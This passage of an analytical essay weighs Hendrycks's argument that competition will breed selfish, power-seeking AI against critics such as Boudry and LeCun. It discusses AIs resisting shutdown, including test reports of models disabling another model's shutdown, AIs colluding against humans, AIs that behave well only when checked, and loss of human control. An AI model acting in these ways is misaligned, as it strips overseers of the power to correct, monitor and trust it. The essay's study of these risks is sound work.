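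This argument does concern motives, but it has weaknesses. AIs would first need to control their own values and much of their own copying, which people now control. It also isn't clear that valuing fitness is the best way to achieve it. Over a very long time, natural selection gave humans desires for food, sex and status, and love for their children, but few people try to maximize copies of their genes. An AI that cared about accurate bookkeeping might win more customers than one that treated every customer as a means to more copies of itself, especially if inspectors could detect the difference.

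Hendrycks makes a similar point against an older scenario in which an AI obsessed with making paperclips takes over the world. He argues that the AI would do poorly among rivals without such a senseless obsession. An obsession with fitness would be less of a handicap, since the AI would be pursuing what selection favors, but other agents would still have reason to distrust it.

Even if fitness convergence happened, the resulting AI would not be egoistic in the ordinary sense, because it would care only about fitness and value its own survival only as a means of spreading. It would delete itself if doing so produced two extra copies elsewhere. It would still be extremely dangerous to people.

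### From favoring kin to hostility toward humans

An AI that favors its own copies has as much reason to compete with other companies' AIs as with people. Lineage selfishness can therefore lead to a conflict between AIs and humanity only if AIs from different lineages take the same side, and kinship alone doesn't give them a reason to. The two sides would also need something to fight over.

Hendrycks overlooks the need for a real conflict when he writes that AIs have no reasons to cooperate with people by default, "so they have reason to compete and conflict with us". A lack of reasons to help someone isn't a reason to fight them. An AI that schedules ships in Rotterdam has no reason to help a farmer in Peru, but it would gain nothing by attacking him and might lose a great deal.

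Conflicts could still arise if AIs and people needed the same land, electricity or water. Hendrycks observes that gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals, even though most people have no particular desire to harm them. The weaker party can therefore suffer without any hostility from the stronger one. But the example supports the prediction about AIs only if AIs need some of the same things as people and are strong enough to take them.

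Hendrycks's proposed defense also makes it look less likely that AIs would all take the same side against humans. He suggests an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, in which many AIs band together with human help against any AI that tries to seize control. Human societies use similar coalitions to resist would-be dictators. The plan requires many AIs to side with people against another AI. If AIs were bound to favor their own kind over humans, the coalition would make people less safe.

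Hendrycks recognizes this danger and says that collusion among the AIs would be catastrophic. He thinks a group of AIs with differing goals may still be safer than one powerful AI. That is a reasonable judgment, but it leaves open whether the AIs would form a common side. He is more definite when he discusses kinship, where he predicts that AIs will tend to cooperate with one another and compete with people.

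### From serving an owner to seeking power

An agent that controls more money, computers and staff can usually do more for its owner, and Hendrycks begins his case for power-seeking with this point. He then says that this would help the agent propagate itself, and that it might coerce its user into continuing to use it. By the end of the passage, the agent is acting against the person it was serving at the start.

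The missing premise is that the owner loses control. Suppose a company lets an AI agent trade with $10 million. The agent has gained influence, but the company can still take the money back. The agent has power of its own only if it can keep the money against the company's wishes, and it seeks power for itself only if it also wants to keep the money.

Hendrycks offers examples from human organizations. Departments in a large company tend to protect their own budgets and make the rest of the company depend on them, and trusted subordinates sometimes overthrow political leaders. These examples show that delegation is risky. But they don't explain how an AI would acquire interests of its own, because departments consist of people who already had careers and ambitions.

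In the essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry argues that owners will select against this kind of disobedience. Even a hostile state that wants killer robots doesn't want robots that kill their makers. He is right about what owners want, but they may still accept some risk of losing control if the rewards are high enough, especially since other people would bear much of the damage.

A simple model shows why. Let *G* be what the owner gains by giving an agent more freedom, and *p* the probability of losing control of it. If that happens, the owner loses *L* and everyone else loses *E*. An owner who considers only the expected gains and losses will take a risk that is bad overall whenever

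$$pL < G < p(L + E)$$

Suppose giving an AI extra freedom earns its owner $1 million but carries a 1% chance of losing control, which would cost the owner $50 million and everyone else $500 million. The owner's expected loss is $500,000, so the extra freedom seems worthwhile to the owner. But the total expected loss is $5.5 million, more than five times the gain. Making the owner liable for all the damage would reverse the decision, if the owner could afford to pay.

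Losing control of an AI doesn't mean that it wants power. If an AI runs an electricity grid and nobody else remembers how to, it would have a great deal of power without having sought any. People may be unable to switch it off even though it has never tried to stop them. Hendrycks compares this dependence to the internet, which people can't realistically shut down and redesign. To seek power for itself, an AI would need a goal that it kept pursuing against its owner's instructions.

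### The strongest consistent version

The argument becomes more convincing if "selfish" refers only to behavior from beginning to end. It then needs these premises:

1. Some conduct that harms outsiders, or makes AIs harder to control, gives the people who use them more money or military strength.
2. The people who choose which AIs to copy often can't detect the harm, don't suffer it, or can't afford to give up the advantage.
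3. Later AIs inherit the conduct, because developers copy or imitate the successful ones.
4. People can now resist such harm partly because companies, governments and AI systems need them, and this need will shrink as AIs take over more work.

It follows that where these conditions hold, harmful conduct will tend to spread, and people will become less able to stop it.

The premise about detection has some support from human history. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them. Many people with predatory tendencies restrain themselves when they might be caught, so they avoid punishment and pass the tendencies on. An AI that misbehaved only when nobody was checking could spread in the same way. Training could produce such an AI without a secret plan, since it could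 behave differently when checked and unchecked without representing either situation as a test.

The premise about people's usefulness needs more care because it depends on who decides which AIs to copy. While companies decide, people are protected only by the law and by the companies' need for them. If AIs later make these decisions, it will matter whether they need people. Human usefulness could therefore disappear in stages, with workers losing bargaining power long before shareholders do.

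Gut bacteria show why relying on usefulness is risky. They help people digest food in return for nutrients and a place to live. When antibiotics kill some of them, others may multiply out of control and cause diarrhea. This happens because the competitors that kept them in check are gone, not because of a change in motives, which bacteria don't have.

Hendrycks suggests designing AIs that can't function properly unless people are doing well. He points to the algae that live inside reef-building corals and give the corals as much as 90% of the organic material they make. Such a partnership can last even though it is unequal. He expects competition to favor AIs that escape this dependence, because working without people would be more efficient. His pessimism is reasonable if many developers can build independent AIs, but less so if regulators can prevent their release.

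This version doesn't establish that the average AI will be harmful. But Hendrycks makes his prediction about the *most influential* AIs, and influence can be very uneven. Suppose 95 harmless agents each control $1 million, while five harmful ones each control $50 million. The harmful agents make up only 5% of the population but control $250 million of the $345 million total, or about 72%, so counting copies alone would understate their influence. Selection could favor harmless agents in most ordinary businesses while harmful ones came to dominate finance or war.

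The remaining argument is a serious one about incentives, and it gives people a reason to act while companies and governments still need them. It doesn't support predictions that AIs will hate humanity or form a common front, or that safety will inevitably decline. Regulation, liability or informed customers could make harmful conduct unprofitable, and by the same argument it should then become rarer.

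Keeping to behavior also has a practical advantage. Hendrycks and other researchers have experimented with an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks an AI's possible actions and blocks immoral ones. Developers could use such a module without settling whether the AI is an egoist, because it checks whether an action would do harm, not why the AI favors it. The module could still fail to detect the harm, and competitors might save money by removing it.

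### The opposite error

Competition can be harmful even if AIs have no selfish instincts, just as the landlord's agent evicts tenants without having any. Some critics of the Darwinian argument come closer than others to overlooking this.

Boudry quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that AIs never had to evolve a survival instinct and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun may be right about the instinct, and he doesn't say here that all those goals will be good. But "we" includes companies and armies whose goals conflict, and an AI that faithfully serves one of them may harm everyone else.

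Boudry and Friederich avoid the error in their academic paper. They warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe" and that their analysis is no reason to be less vigilant. They add that if a deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, it would be little consolation that natural selection was not to blame. They conclude only that it is "not clear" that competition will favor selfish traits.

Boudry makes stronger claims elsewhere. The summary of his Foresight Institute talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, calls it "unlikely" that AIs will become selfish or power-hungry even in a highly competitive race. A flaw in the argument for selfish AI isn't enough to justify that prediction. Because the prediction is about selfishness, it also leaves room for other kinds of harm. His Quillette article is more careful, claiming only that selection by itself doesn't guarantee selfish or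 dangerous AI.

The summary of his article for Human Progress contains the clearest case of the error. It states that AIs are "not subject to natural selection" but domesticated by human control, which means people shape them to be "cooperative and safe". This treats domestication as a guarantee of safety, which he and Friederich warned against. The article itself is more careful about selection, since it says natural and artificial selection "really amount to the same thing".

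The article also claims that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness "and other worrying traits". Its own example of fighting dogs contradicts this, because people bred them for aggression. In the longer essay, Boudry admits that developers racing one another may release dangerous and untested products. The Human Progress version omits that warning.

Both versions use an animal from Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. It resembles a cow, wants to be eaten, and recommends its own best cuts to diners. In the Human Progress article, Boudry writes that developers should aim for this level of submission. An AI like that would never resist being switched off, which would remove one serious danger. But it would also willingly empty a pensioner's bank account for a criminal.

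Docile behavior can also coexist with self-interested motives, as it does in dogs. Boudry notes in his longer essay that sheep and pigs still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Years of obedience therefore wouldn't prove that an AI has no selfish motives.

### What each claim needs

The table lists six claims people make about AI and competition. For each claim, it gives the weakest sense of "selfish" that would be enough to support it, the extra premise it needs, and the state of the evidence.

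| Claim | Weakest sense that suffices | Extra premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that spread will predominate | Replicator selfishness | Their advantage lasts, and later versions inherit the features behind it | Close to true by definition, and simulated markets show such features spreading |
| Competition favors AIs that harm outsiders | Behavioral selfishness | Harm to outsiders goes with more copies in the market concerned | Mixed. Training for sales and votes made some models less honest, but competition has not prevented aviation from becoming safer |
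| AIs will resist shutdown | None. An unfinished task is enough | The AI expects shutdown to interfere with a goal and can prevent it | Models have disabled the shutdown of other models in tests, for reasons that remain unclear |
| AIs will favor AIs | Lineage selfishness, if "AIs" means copies and relatives | For AIs in general, a shared interest or a learned preference | Models often prefer AI-written text, but familiar style may explain much of this |
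| AIs will want power for themselves | Egoistic motive | A reason to expect that motive, and not just a useful strategy | Mostly theoretical. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect it but no observed case |
| Humans will lose control | None. Obedient AIs could be enough | People delegate important decisions and can't take them back | Plausible scenarios and partial precedents, with disagreement about whether leaders would lose control too |

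Two of the most alarming claims, that AIs will resist shutdown and that humans will lose control, don't require selfishness in any of the five senses, so someone who rejects everything Hendrycks says about selfish AI could still accept both. The claim that AIs will want power for themselves is the hardest to support, because it is about what AIs want as well as what they do.

Evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for another. If a model blocks its own shutdown in a test, that supports the claim that AIs will resist shutdown, at least in similar conditions. The same result would support the claim that AIs want power for themselves only if researchers had ruled out other explanations for the behavior and shown that the model wanted more than to keep running.
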